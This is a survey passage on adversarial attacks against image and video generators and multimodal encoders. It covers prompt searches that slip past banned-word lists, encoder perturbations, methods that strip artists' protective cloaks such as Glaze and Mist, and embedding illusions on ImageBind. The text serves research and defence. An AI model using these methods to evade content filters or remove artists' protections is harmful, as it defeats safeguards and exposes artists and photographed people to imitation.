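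An untargeted attack can count as a success if it changes the picture in almost any way. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024) tried the harder task of making Stable Diffusion v2.1 draw a particular object that the prompt didn't mention. They used 100 prompts, such as one about a dalmatian chasing a ball, and ten target objects, including a panda, a pizza and a tractor.

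They used a form of relaxed gradient search. They first generated reference pictures of the target, then adjusted the prompt's embedding to resemble CLIP's embeddings of those pictures. To reduce the loss from rounding, they replaced each continuous embedding with the nearest real token's embedding at every step, before calculating the gradient. Attacks on physical objects do something similar when they simulate printing during the optimisation.

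The target appeared in 17.9 percent of images when the attack added five tokens to the prompt, and in 25.7 percent when it instead replaced the words other than nouns. Unaltered prompts produced the target in 0.1 percent of images, and two earlier attacks produced it in at most 1.3 percent under the same rules.

Many of the successful additions were words that meant the target. Zhang and colleagues had banned the words most closely related to it, but the search found others. For a cockerel it found "pollo", the Spanish for chicken. For a warplane it found "spitfire", and for a tractor "deere", the name of a manufacturer. When CLIP classified the altered prompt itself as a description of the target, the target appeared in at least one of ten images 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent for all altered prompts. A generator that draws a chicken when the prompt contains "pollo"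 has arguably done what it was asked. The attack gets round a list of banned words, but it is weaker evidence of a flaw in the generator than the robots were.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change a picture's style, for example to watercolour, without changing its subject. Using an approach similar to that of Zhuang and colleagues, they estimated which dimensions of the embedding carried the subject, and they penalised changes to those dimensions. With the penalty, the generator kept the original object in 87.8 percent of images but used the target style in only 10.5 percent. Without it, the figures were 71.4 and 39.3 percent. The parts of an embedding that carry subject and style evidently overlap, so an attack that changes one will often disturb the other.

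Truong and colleagues survey a further use of crafted prompts, which is to obtain sensitive content that a generator's filters are meant to block.

### Typing errors and ordinary prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) limits the search to three kinds of error that people could plausibly make without an attacker. Typing slips turn "red" into "rde" and "sky" into "skky", look-alike substitutions turn "on" into "0n", with a zero, and sound-alike substitutions turn "a red ball" into "a read ball". A greedy search then picks the errors that do the most damage, so the method tests the worst plausible mistakes rather than typical ones.

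"Read" is a different English word, and a generator that draws what a new word means is responding correctly to its prompt. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, cite work in which changing one letter produced another word and the generator drew the new object. When they attacked generators, they therefore ruled out any change that created a new English word. They also avoided swapping whole words, partly because an earlier study had found that 56.5 percent of its word-level attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

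Under these rules, they attacked Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger model from 2023 that uses two CLIP text encoders. They altered two characters in each of the first five captions of MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For two of the five, SDXL produced a completely different picture. Five captions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results show that the problem persisted after the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

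Abad Rocamora and colleagues then applied adversarial training to the text encoder. For each training sentence, they tried up to 50 random positions and then 50 random characters, and kept the single change that moved the embedding furthest. They trained a new encoder to give the altered sentence the same embedding that the old encoder gave the original. Because the new encoder still produces the kind of embeddings the generator was trained on, the generator does not need retraining.

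They measured the improvement by having the encoders sort news articles by topic. With the worst single-character change in each text, Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder got 44.7 percent right, and the retrained version got 60.1 percent. Accuracy on unaltered text fell only slightly, from 74.4 to 73.9 percent. In SDXL, the retrained encoders raised the CLIP score for altered captions, and all five test pictures resembled the originals, although one showed the wrong number of objects.

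Some prompts fail without any misspelling. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that Stable Diffusion struggles with prompts that name several objects and may give one object's colour to another. Attackers can also search for such prompts. Li and colleagues describe SAGE, a 2024 method that uses a language model to add natural-sounding text to a prompt so that the generator produces unintended content. These failures are easier to judge than the effects of nonsense prompts, because a person can tell from the prompt what the picture should contain.

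### Newer text encoders

Zhuang, Xia, Zhang, Abad Rocamora and their colleagues all attacked CLIP text encoders. Many newer generators use a language model instead of CLIP or alongside it, and there is much less evidence about attacks on those generators.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that ordinary noise in the prompt lowered the CLIP score of FLUX-1.1-Pro, a commercial image generator, only from 32.05 to 32.00 on a scale of 100. The open models in the FLUX family use both CLIP and a language model called T5. But nobody had optimised the noise against the generator, so the test resembles Zhuang and colleagues' random characters, which also had little effect on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

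The best evidence comes from video. In December 2025, Li and colleagues tested four text-to-video diffusion models. One used a CLIP text encoder, two used T5 and one used Llama, another language model. The team adapted Zhuang and colleagues' attack to each model's encoder and ran all three searches. A separate model, ViCLIP, scored each video out of 100 for how well it matched the original prompt.

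Li and colleagues also designed two attacks that generate videos and use the scores to guide the search. One puts a single word in front of the prompt after trying 64 candidates. The other replaces up to three words with synonyms. The table gives the fall in the score, using the best of the three searches for Zhuang and colleagues' attack:

| Model | Text encoder | Score without attack | Zhuang and colleagues' attack | One added word | Synonyms |
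|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 81.1 | 3.3 | 25.1 | 24.4 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 79.8 | 2.8 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 80.1 | 2.4 | 30.1 | 25.6 |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 83.0 | 0.8 | 21.4 | 24.2 |

The attack on the text encoder failed on all four models. The encoder type can't be the main reason, because the attack did almost as badly on ModelScope, which uses CLIP and builds on Stable Diffusion. And the models with newer encoders were about as vulnerable as ModelScope to the attacks that used the finished video.

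To find out why the older attack failed, Li and colleagues measured how far it moved each prompt's embedding on ModelScope and how much it degraded the video. The rank correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08, so the two were practically unrelated. The added words moved the embeddings by a similar distance but degraded the videos far more.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a difference between images and video, but Xia and colleagues' results on long image prompts suggest otherwise. With those prompts too, Zhuang and colleagues' searches moved the embedding moderately, to a cosine similarity of about 0.8, without affecting the picture. Only much larger movements had a clear effect. A moderate movement seems to do damage only in certain directions, and the attacker can't tell which from the cosine similarity.

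A face recogniser fails once the similarity is lowered far enough. But in a generator, the embedding is only an intermediate result, and the denoiser can produce a suitable picture from many different embeddings. An attacker who has only the text encoder is therefore optimising a rough substitute for the goal.

### What counts as an error

The same text encoder can be used for recognition, for example in a search engine that finds pictures from a description. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested their attack on this kind of search with 1,000 captions, each with a known matching photograph, so it was clear when a search had failed. The attack altered each caption to resemble an unrelated sentence. The right photograph came first for 49.1 percent of unaltered captions, 37.3 percent with one altered character and 30.7 percent with two.

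A generator has no such list of answers, so a reasonable test is whether an illustrator who received the altered prompt would draw the same picture. The bicycle prompt probably passes, because an illustrator would assume the stray characters were a typo and ignore them. "Pollo" fails, and a class name with three wrong letters may fail too.

Li and colleagues' attacks include clear cases of both kinds. When they changed "a panda drinking coffee" to "a panda drink coffee", CogVideoX's video no longer showed a panda, although the prompt still plainly included one. But one of their synonym attacks turned "a cow running to join a herd" into "a moo-cow lam to conjoin a herd", which many people would have trouble illustrating. The added words are often nouns, such as "pomelo" in front of a sentence about a cat. It might be fair for that video to include a pomelo, but it should still show the cat.

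The random starting noise is another difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues generated ten images per attack because of it. With five added tokens, 17.9 percent of all images showed the target, and 35.1 percent of attacks produced it at least once in ten tries. If every image had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be

1 − (1 − 0.179)¹⁰ ≈ 86 percent

The actual figure is much lower, so the successes were concentrated in certain combinations of prompt and target. Prompts that worked at least once produced the target in about half their images (17.9 divided by 35.1), depending on the noise. The turtle was more reliable, since a classifier took it for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

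Counting an attack as successful if any of several images shows the target also inflates its success rate. In the style tests, unaltered prompts produced the target style in 3.7 percent of images, but at least once in ten tries for 17.5 percent of prompt-style pairs. With the attack's added tokens, that share was 28.3 percent, so more than half of the attack's apparent success could have occurred without it.

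Selection may also affect the video results. The damage from adding one word to a ModelScope prompt grew from 11.9 points with 8 candidate words to 25.1 points with 64. More candidates give the attacker more chances to find a harmful word, but also more chances to pick a video that turned out badly by chance. Researchers could separate these effects by generating 64 videos from the unaltered prompt with different starting noise and checking how low the worst one scores.

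Attacks are often evaluated with a model related to the one under attack. Zhuang and colleagues attacked CLIP and measured the result with a CLIP score, and Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to decide whether the target object was in the picture. This is less circular than it sounds, because the score compares the finished image with the *original* prompt, which doesn't contain the adversarial characters, and because an ordinary generated picture isn't computed to fool CLIP's image encoder.

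But Abad Rocamora and colleagues scored their pictures with CLIP too. They used a different CLIP model from the ones inside the generators, which removes the peculiarities of a single encoder but not the weaknesses that CLIP models have in common. They cite evidence that CLIP treats a sentence somewhat like a bag of words, with little regard to word order. A CLIP score might therefore barely distinguish a red ball on green grass from a green ball on red grass. An attack that made the generator swap the colours would then be counted as a failure, even if the mistake was obvious to a person.

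Other automatic judges also have problems. *Imag-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether generators follow instructions, uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to judge what its designers call cohesiveness. Qwen3-VL's verdicts rarely agreed with people's more than 70 percent of the time, even after the designers rephrased the questions. To count objects and check their size and position, *Imag-Eval* uses an object detector instead. A detector would also judge attacks that erase or insert an object more directly, since it could detect whether the bicycle is in the image.

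## Attacking an image generator through the images it is given

An attacker who can change an input image can adjust it in small gradient steps, which a prompt doesn't allow. The attacker still has to decide what counts as an error, so researchers began with autoencoders, generators whose output should roughly match their input. An autoencoder compresses a picture with an encoder and rebuilds it with a decoder.

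Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked two generators built this way in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*. They imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latent representations instead of pictures. The sender encodes what looks like a photograph of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the encoding into a request for money.

### Making an autoencoder return a different picture

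Kos and colleagues tried three attacks, each of which looks for an altered picture x* that minimises

λ‖x − x*‖₂ + L(x*)

The first term keeps x* close to the original picture x, and L measures how far the attack is from its goal. For the classifier attack, the researchers trained a classifier on the latent representations and used its loss for the label they wanted. For the reconstruction attack, L compared the decoder's output with the picture they wanted it to produce. The latent attack compared only latent representations:

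L(x*) = ‖Enc(x*) − Enc(y)‖₂

Here Enc is the encoder and y is a picture of the attacker's choice.

On handwritten digits, the classifier attack always fooled the attached classifier, but the decoder often produced something other than the intended digit. Fooling the classifier is evidently easier than controlling the generator's output. The latent attack turned almost every digit into a zero. On photographs of house numbers, about 85 of 100 latent attacks produced convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 reconstruction attacks. The reconstruction attack did better on faces, but the latent attack was three to four times as fast because it never runs the decoder.

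Some of the changes were easy to see. In a sample of 12 altered house numbers, two already looked like zeros, and a viewer could read two more as either a zero or the original digit. A decoder that returned a zero for those was arguably correct.

In a latent diffusion model, an attacker can aim at the encoder, the denoiser or both.

### Turning the training loss round

Training adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce its error in predicting noise. An attacker can leave the weights alone and adjust the picture to increase the same error:

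maximise over δ: E over t, ε ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t)‖²

Here zₜ is the latent representation Enc(x + δ) after the software has mixed in the noise ε for step t, and no pixel may change by more than the perturbation budget. The encoder-only counterpart leaves out the denoiser:

minimise over δ: ‖Enc(x + δ) − Enc(y)‖²

This is the latent attack of Kos and colleagues, with a fixed budget in place of the penalty on size.

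Projected gradient descent works for both objectives. For the first, the attacker draws a random step and random noise at each iteration, so the perturbation has to work on average across them, much as a printed pattern has to work from many angles. The gradient runs back through the denoiser and then the encoder, which takes more time and memory than attacking the encoder alone. *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports about 65 seconds and 16 gigabytes of graphics memory per picture, compared with 30 seconds and 8 gigabytes for the encoder-only attack.

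People who perturb images to attack a recogniser usually want to evade it, whereas those who target a generator are usually artists or the subjects of photographs who want to stop others from editing the picture or imitating its style. Researchers therefore call the same computation an attack or a protection, depending on whose side they take. These perturbations are cloaks, like those Fawkes adds to photographs of faces, and they succeed when they spoil the generator's output.

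An imitator will often train the generator further on the protected pictures. The ideal perturbation then solves

max over δ [ min over θ of L(θ, x + δ) ]

where θ stands for the generator's weights and L is the training loss. Adversarial training has the same two operations in the opposite order, because there the defender of the model chooses first. Here the artist does, and has to find a perturbation that withstands any training the imitator may try later. Solving this exactly would mean training a model for every candidate perturbation. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, note that researchers often simplify the problem and just maximise the loss.

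### What the protection tools optimise

The best-known tools combine these objectives in different ways:

| Tool | What it protects | What its perturbation does |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Photographs, against editing | Moves the latent representation towards that of a target picture |
| AdvDM | Paintings, against imitation | Raises the denoiser's error |
| Mist | Paintings, against imitation | Does both, with a repeating pattern as the target picture |
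| Glaze | An artist's style | Moves the latent representation towards that of a different style |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Photographs of people | Raises the denoiser's error, allowing for further training |

Anti-DreamBooth is named after DreamBooth, a method for training a generator on a few photographs of a person so that it can produce new ones. Anti-DreamBooth comes closer than most methods to addressing the full problem, because it computes the perturbation using a surrogate model trained on both clean and partly altered pictures.

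PhotoGuard also has a stronger version, which computes gradients through the whole editing process. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, call it impractical because of the computing resources it needs. The user would also need to know in advance how someone would edit the picture.

Glaze hinders a model from picking up the style of the protected pictures, whereas Nightshade corrupts training by making a model associate an artist's style with unrelated concepts (University of Cambridge, 2025). Because Nightshade is a poisoning attack meant to damage the model itself, it could harm people who have never seen the altered pictures. Both tools can take effect during training, but Glaze only has to make the model imitate one artist poorly to succeed.

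### Latent and pixel-space models

By 2024, several teams had shown that such perturbations could ruin the output of diffusion models, but Xue and Chen pointed out that those teams had tested only latent models. Xue and Chen then compared three latent models with three pixel-space models. For each, they altered pictures using projected gradient descent to raise the denoiser's error, then ran an ordinary image-to-image edit on them.

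They measured the damage mainly with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures. A higher value means that the edited pictures look less like the reference set. The table gives the FID of the edited pictures for each perturbation budget:

| Model | Type | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Transformer | Latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
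| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel-space | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixel-space | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixel-space | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

At 8/255, the FID rose from 44 to 178 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 but only from 109 to 110 for Guided Diffusion. Even at 16/255, no pixel-space model's FID changed by more than 2. The researchers used ImageNet photographs for some models and a mixed set of artwork, portraits, landscapes and cartoons for others, so only the changes in FID are comparable between models.

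Other measures changed slightly. At 16/255, the structural similarity between Guided Diffusion's edits and the original pictures fell from 0.66 to 0.57, though some of this may be the perturbation showing through. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, it fell from 0.68 to 0.34. Xue and Chen also tested pixel-space models against the stronger version of PhotoGuard and an improved targeted attack, and neither attack worked.

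Their explanation is that a pixel-space denoiser receives the perturbation mixed with random noise, and it was trained to handle noise of every strength. Suppose an edit starts from step 300 of the 1,000 in Ho and colleagues' schedule, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1. The noise then has a typical size of 0.78, while a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to at most 0.04. This difference in size can't be the whole explanation, because a computed perturbation can fool a classifier that copes with much larger random noise, though classifiers aren't usually trained to remove noise.

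The comparison has two weaknesses. Researchers designed the attacks for latent models, so a better attack may exist for pixel-space ones, just as multi-step attacks broke classifiers that had resisted one-step attacks. The second stage of DeepFloyd IF also receives a small copy of the picture as a guide, and Xue and Chen left that copy unaltered, which probably helped the model restore the picture. Guided Diffusion has no such guide, so its result is more convincing.

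### Evidence that the encoder is the weak part

The encoder is probably what makes latent models vulnerable, since pixel-space models don't have one. Xue and colleagues had already argued this in 2023. They found that a perturbation could change the latent representation up to ten times as much as it changed the pixels, after scaling the two for comparison. When they encoded a protected picture and decoded it without the denoiser, the result had the same kinds of distortion as a full edit.

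They then attacked the latent representation directly, bypassing the encoder. They allowed changes nearly ten times as large as they had allowed in pixels, but the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. They showed this with examples and did not give a success rate.

They also computed AdvDM's perturbation without the gradient through the denoiser, which halved the time and memory required. The FID of lightly edited pictures was 242.5 with this version and 251.8 with the original, compared with 62.4 for unprotected pictures. The gradient through the denoiser evidently contributed little.

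Perturbations computed to *lower* the denoiser's error also protected pictures, by making the edits blurry (FID 199.5). Edits fail whether the attack raises or lowers that error, so it can't be the only thing that determines whether an edit works.

The blurry edits also show the limits of FID as a measure of protection. The researchers' own preferred method, which lowers the error and skips the denoiser's gradient, reached an FID of only 206.0, compared with 342.5 for PhotoGuard, yet people rated its protection higher, at 4.34 against 3.23. FID is therefore a poor way to choose between tools, although the gap between these models and pixel-space models was far too large for this to affect that comparison.

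Xue and Chen both worked on the 2023 research, so the two papers aren't independent. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues modified Anti-DreamBooth to attack latent representations directly, then trained Stable Diffusion on the results. The attack changed the pictures' style but was much less effective than one that used the encoder's gradients. They also followed a perturbation through a pixel-space denoiser. It caused substantial differences in some later layers, but these had mostly disappeared by the output.

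### A conflicting result

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They attacked eight components of Stable Diffusion v1.5 separately, each time changing the picture so that the output of component m moved as far as possible from its original value:

maximise over δ: ‖fₘ(x + δ) − fₘ(x)‖₂

They tested 100 pictures with five editing prompts each and a budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. The table gives the CLIP score of the edited pictures against those prompts, on a scale of 100:

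| Component attacked | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.74 |
| None, with random noise added | 34.18 |
| Encoder | 33.82 |
| Denoiser, convolutional blocks | 29.89 |
| Layer just before the decoder | 33.17 |

The attack on the encoder did little more damage than random noise, while the attack on the denoiser's convolutional blocks did by far the most. Zhang, Xu and colleagues concluded that the denoiser was the most vulnerable part. For inpainting, however, where the generator fills in only part of a picture, the encoder attack lowered the CLIP score slightly more than the denoiser attack did.

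However, they made every change in the pixels, so even a perturbation aimed at the denoiser first passed through the encoder and could exploit the encoder's sensitivity, which an attack on the latent representation can't do. Their results therefore don't show that a denoiser would be vulnerable by itself, and the pixel-space tests suggest that it wouldn't be.

They show that changing the encoder's output as much as possible isn't always the best way to spoil a picture. The encoder attack pushed the latent representation away from its starting value in any direction, whereas PhotoGuard pulls it towards that of a chosen picture. Kos and colleagues had also found that pushing the representation away usually failed. In attacks on text encoders, too, the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

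The editing strength may matter too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used 0.7, while Xue and colleagues used 0.2 and 0.3. A stronger edit keeps less of the encoder's output, which would weaken an attack on the encoder. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also fixed the random seed. If they optimised the attack for the same noise they used in the test, the denoiser would have been an easier target than in normal use.

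The evidence still suggests that the encoder is the main reason faint perturbations work on latent models. But an attacker can use the denoiser's gradients to find more damaging ways to exploit the encoder.

### Cleaning protected pictures

If these perturbations don't affect a pixel-space model, someone could use the model to remove them from a protected picture before editing it. Xue and Chen tested this with DeepFloyd IF on perturbations of 16/255. AdvDM's perturbation had raised the FID of edited pictures from 166 to 297, and purification with DeepFloyd IF lowered it to 161. JPEG compression left it at 296. Purification with a latent diffusion model left it at 300, because the perturbations also affected that model.

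Yang and colleagues tried to design a perturbation that would survive purification. Their method, AntiPure, targets the pixel-space model that purifies the image instead of the generator that the imitator later trains. It raises the purifier's error, adds fine detail to the picture the purifier predicts, and makes the purifier's predictions at different steps more alike.

They tested AntiPure on photographs of faces. After purifying the pictures, they trained Stable Diffusion on them with DreamBooth, generated new portraits, and used ArcFace to compare these with the real person. A lower similarity means better protection:

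| Perturbation | CelebA-HQ faces | VGGFace2 faces |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.656 | 0.592 |
| Mist | 0.669 | 0.594 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.642 | 0.594 |
| AntiPure | 0.611 | 0.548 |

AntiPure did best on both sets, but the margin was small. The similarity was 0.694 for unprotected, unpurified CelebA-HQ photographs. Some of the drop to 0.611 may come from purification itself, since the main comparison doesn't include unprotected photographs that were purified. A system with ArcFace's threshold set at 0.35, like the surveillance system described earlier, would usually still match a portrait that scored 0.611.

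Yang and colleagues aim for visible flaws that let people recognise the portraits as fake, and don't claim to hide anyone's identity. AntiPure also requires full access to the purification model, and an imitator could choose a different one. Still, its effect grew with repeated purification, while Anti-DreamBooth's mostly faded. Pixel-space denoisers can therefore be attacked, though with difficulty.

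### How much protection artists get

Artists need to know whether people would accept the imitations, and neither FID nor face similarity measures this. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) used human judges to test it in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected the work of five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from 2022, on 18 pictures per artist. They tried four ways of getting around the protection, mostly with standard image-processing tools.

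For each of ten prompts, five people compared the quality and style of two pictures, one from the model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on unprotected art. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the picture from the model trained on protected art. A score near zero means that the protection worked, while 50 percent means that it failed completely, because people would choose each picture about half the time if the protection had no effect.

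The most effective of the four methods, based on image upscaling, had a median score above 40 percent against every tool. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2 percent) and contemporary ones (43.5 percent). When the researchers picked the best of the four results for each prompt, the imitations did better than those from unprotected art. That comparison favours the imitator, who gets four attempts against one, but a real imitator could also make several attempts and keep the best.

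Glaze performed poorly even when nobody tried to bypass it. People preferred the imitation from Glaze-protected art about 30 percent of the time, while the figures in Glaze's original evaluation imply at most 10 percent. Hönig and colleagues traced the difference to small changes in how they had trained the generator, which an artist cannot control.

The judges were paid online workers, not artists. Hönig and colleagues had wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue that ordinary viewers' judgments still matter because those viewers are potential customers. This is reasonable if the concern is lost sales, though an artist might notice differences in style that most buyers would miss.

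Glaze's developers had criticised IMPRESS, an earlier method for removing Glaze's protection, for relying on automatic scores and for working poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues' study addresses both objections. They told the developers of the affected tools about their results before publication, and Glaze's team responded with version 2.1, designed to resist the specific methods in the study. Hönig and colleagues replied that, as with face cloaks, an update can't protect pictures already published, and that an imitator could adapt again. They had found the 2.0 versions of Glaze and Mist no better than the versions they tested first.

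### Recognising the perturbation

A protection tool must be easy for artists to obtain, but this also makes its perturbations easy to study. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to produce protected pictures and trained a system to recognise and remove the perturbations. It detected 99.98 percent of pictures protected with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on unprotected ones. It also worked on Glaze, and a single model could recognise several kinds of protection.

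*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this to the regularity of the perturbations, which are simpler and more structured than the pictures they alter. The detection rate is a more serious problem for Nightshade than for Glaze. A company that can identify poisoned pictures can leave them out of its training data without cleaning them, but an artist using Glaze is still protected if the imitator detects the perturbation and gives up on the picture.

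*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models can also defeat these protections. Unlike LightShed, they don't need training on examples of protected pictures.

### Protection differs between artworks

Hönig and colleagues noticed that protection varied greatly between artists, and complained that the tools gave artists no way to check how well their own work was protected. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, using 300 artworks and six protection methods, including PhotoGuard and AdvDM. They protected each artwork at several strengths, trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on it alone, and measured how much worse the imitation became.

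An artwork counted as protected if its score passed a threshold at which human raters judged that about half the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When every artwork was treated with the same method at the same strength, 17.8 percent fell short of the threshold on one measure of style, as did 48.4 percent of the quarter that were hardest to protect. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others, so the difficulty seems to depend largely on the artwork.

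This makes it possible to estimate the protection in advance. Kang and colleagues trained a predictor on features of the artwork and on how existing models responded to its protected version. Its typical error was 0.166 on a scale where 0 means no protection and 1 means that the imitation captures the style no better than an untrained model would. Training a generator once and using the result as the estimate still gave an error of 0.153, because training is partly random. It also took about eight times the computing resources.

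They then used the predictions to choose a method and strength for each artwork. At the same average visibility, the share of artworks that fell short dropped from 17.8 to 3.8 percent. Those figures apply to imitators who don't try to remove the perturbation. Under strong purification, no method or strength protected many of the artworks, and the predictor could only warn artists of this before they posted their pictures.

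## Inputs that fool both kinds of model, and patterns made by generators

The tools that protect art mostly exploit an autoencoder's encoder. Some generators instead take in pictures through an encoder from a recogniser such as CLIP, and draw a new picture from the resulting embedding of the original's content. A classifier can use the same embedding to choose a label, so one altered picture might mislead both the generator and the classifier.

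### One perturbation for a classifier and a generator

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, tested this on ImageBind, an encoder that places images, text, sound and other data in one embedding space. They took a photograph x and an unrelated text y, then used projected gradient descent to bring their embeddings together:

minimise over δ: 1 − cos( Enc_image(x + δ), Enc_text(y) )

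Impersonation in face recognition has the same objective, but the target is another person's face rather than the text. The attacker needs the encoder but doesn't need to know which classifier or generator will later use the embedding.

The researchers used 100 ImageNet photographs and gave each a random false label as its target. Unaltered photographs had an average similarity of 0.29 with their correct captions. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, the altered photographs reached 0.57 with their false captions, and a classifier that used ImageBind chose the false label 93 percent of the time. At 16/255, the similarity was 0.96 and the attack always succeeded.

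Real photographs have low similarity to their captions, partly because training only requires a photograph to be closer to its own caption than to others. An attacker can therefore alter a picture so that it is much closer to a caption than a real photograph of the same thing is.

To test image generation, Zhang and colleagues passed the embeddings to BindDiffusion, a diffusion model that can draw pictures from them. They then labelled everything with a separate classifier that didn't use ImageBind. The table gives results for a budget of 16/255:

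| Picture shown to the separate classifier | Original label | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 85% | 0% |
| Altered photograph | 77% | 0% |
| Picture generated from the original photograph | 42% | 0% |
| Picture generated from the altered photograph | 0% | 64% |

The perturbation made BindDiffusion draw the target in 64 percent of cases, or 92 percent if the target only had to be among the classifier's top five labels. BindDiffusion wasn't very good even without an attack, since the classifier correctly labelled only 42 percent of the pictures it made from unaltered photographs.

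The separate classifier never chose the target label for the altered photographs, and it still recognised 77 percent of them correctly. The perturbation fooled a classifier and a generator because both used ImageBind, but it had little effect on a model with a different encoder.

### Why the generator was harder to fool

Zhang and colleagues also attacked ImageBind using only queries. When they stopped each search as soon as the classifier gave the false label, the average similarity was 0.26. These attacks fooled the classifier 98 percent of the time, but the generator's pictures never received the target label. When they continued to 100,000 queries per photograph, the similarity rose to 0.37 and the generator produced the target 38 percent of the time.

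A classifier picks the nearest label on its list, so the false label only has to be slightly closer than the others. A generator has no such list, and at a similarity of 0.26 the embedding probably still contained too much of the original photograph, or too little of the target, to produce a recognisable picture of the target. Attacks on text encoders had a similar problem, because moving a prompt's embedding a moderate distance often left the picture unchanged.

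### Transfer between related encoders

The perturbations transferred almost perfectly between some encoders and hardly at all between others. Those computed on ImageBind always fooled a version of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) that used the same transformer design, but never fooled the ResNet version. Those computed on AudioCLIP, another encoder for images, text and sound, fooled the ResNet version 92 percent of the time but had no effect on ImageBind.

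ImageBind started from a transformer version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP started from a ResNet version. Further training could also prevent the attack from transferring. It worked on a partly trained copy of AudioCLIP but not on the finished model.

Optimising one perturbation on both versions of OpenCLIP overcame the difference in design. The perturbation fooled ImageBind every time and the partly trained AudioCLIP 90 percent of the time. The same approach produced clothing patterns for two object detectors at once.

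Only 3 percent of such perturbations worked directly against Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon whose design is secret. Zhang and colleagues then refined them with an average of about 18,000 queries each, at about $1.08 per image, which raised the success rate to 42 percent on a sample of 50 images. That figure is for classification, and the ImageBind results suggest it would be lower for image generation.

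JPEG compression reduced the attack's success against ImageBind from 100 to 5 percent. When the researchers simulated the compression during optimisation, success rose to 88 percent. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, instead purify the picture with generative models such as variational autoencoders, draw several versions, and combine the results. They report attack success rates near zero on ImageBind. The JPEG result suggests that this defence also needs testing against an attacker who includes the purification in the optimisation.

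### A recogniser's patch in a generator's input

Adding the toaster patch to a generator's input picture might change what the generator draws if its encoder is closely related to one of the models used to compute the patch. The separate classifier's results suggest that the effect would be much weaker with an unrelated encoder. But Zhang and colleagues used faint perturbations, and a large patch might transfer better.

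If the generator takes in the picture through an autoencoder, it will most likely produce a picture with a colourful sticker in it, because that kind of encoder is designed to preserve the picture's appearance. There is even less reason to expect a patch that hides people from a detector to work, because it is optimised to lower the confidence of candidate boxes, which a generator doesn't have.

These are predictions from experiments on encoders, not results from testing patches. A fair test would use the same patch on a recogniser and on several generators, with an ordinary sticker of the same size as a control.

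### Written words

People can fool CLIP without computing an adversarial pattern. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021), a study from OpenAI, describes individual units inside CLIP that respond to the same concept in different forms. One responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP label it a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words could also mislead the model.

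These typographic attacks work because CLIP learned from pictures paired with text. Words visible in a picture often appear in its caption, so reading them helps CLIP match the two. But CLIP doesn't reliably separate what a picture shows from what is written on it.

*Not Just Text* (2024) tested diffusion models guided by CLIP's embedding of an input picture. It reports that words written on the input picture made the generated picture score significantly higher for similarity to those words. Adding "ignore text" to the prompt made almost no difference. Stable Diffusion 3, which took in the picture through an autoencoder, was less sensitive to the written words. An autoencoder records words as shapes, whereas CLIP also represents their meaning.

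The scores may overstate the effect, because they also came from CLIP. If the generator merely copied the letters into its picture, CLIP could give a high score because of those letters, even though nothing else had changed. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) shows letters appearing this way in pictures from VQGAN+CLIP, an older system that adjusts a picture until CLIP matches it to the prompt. For prompts such as "peas" and "corn", the system drew the word as well as the food.

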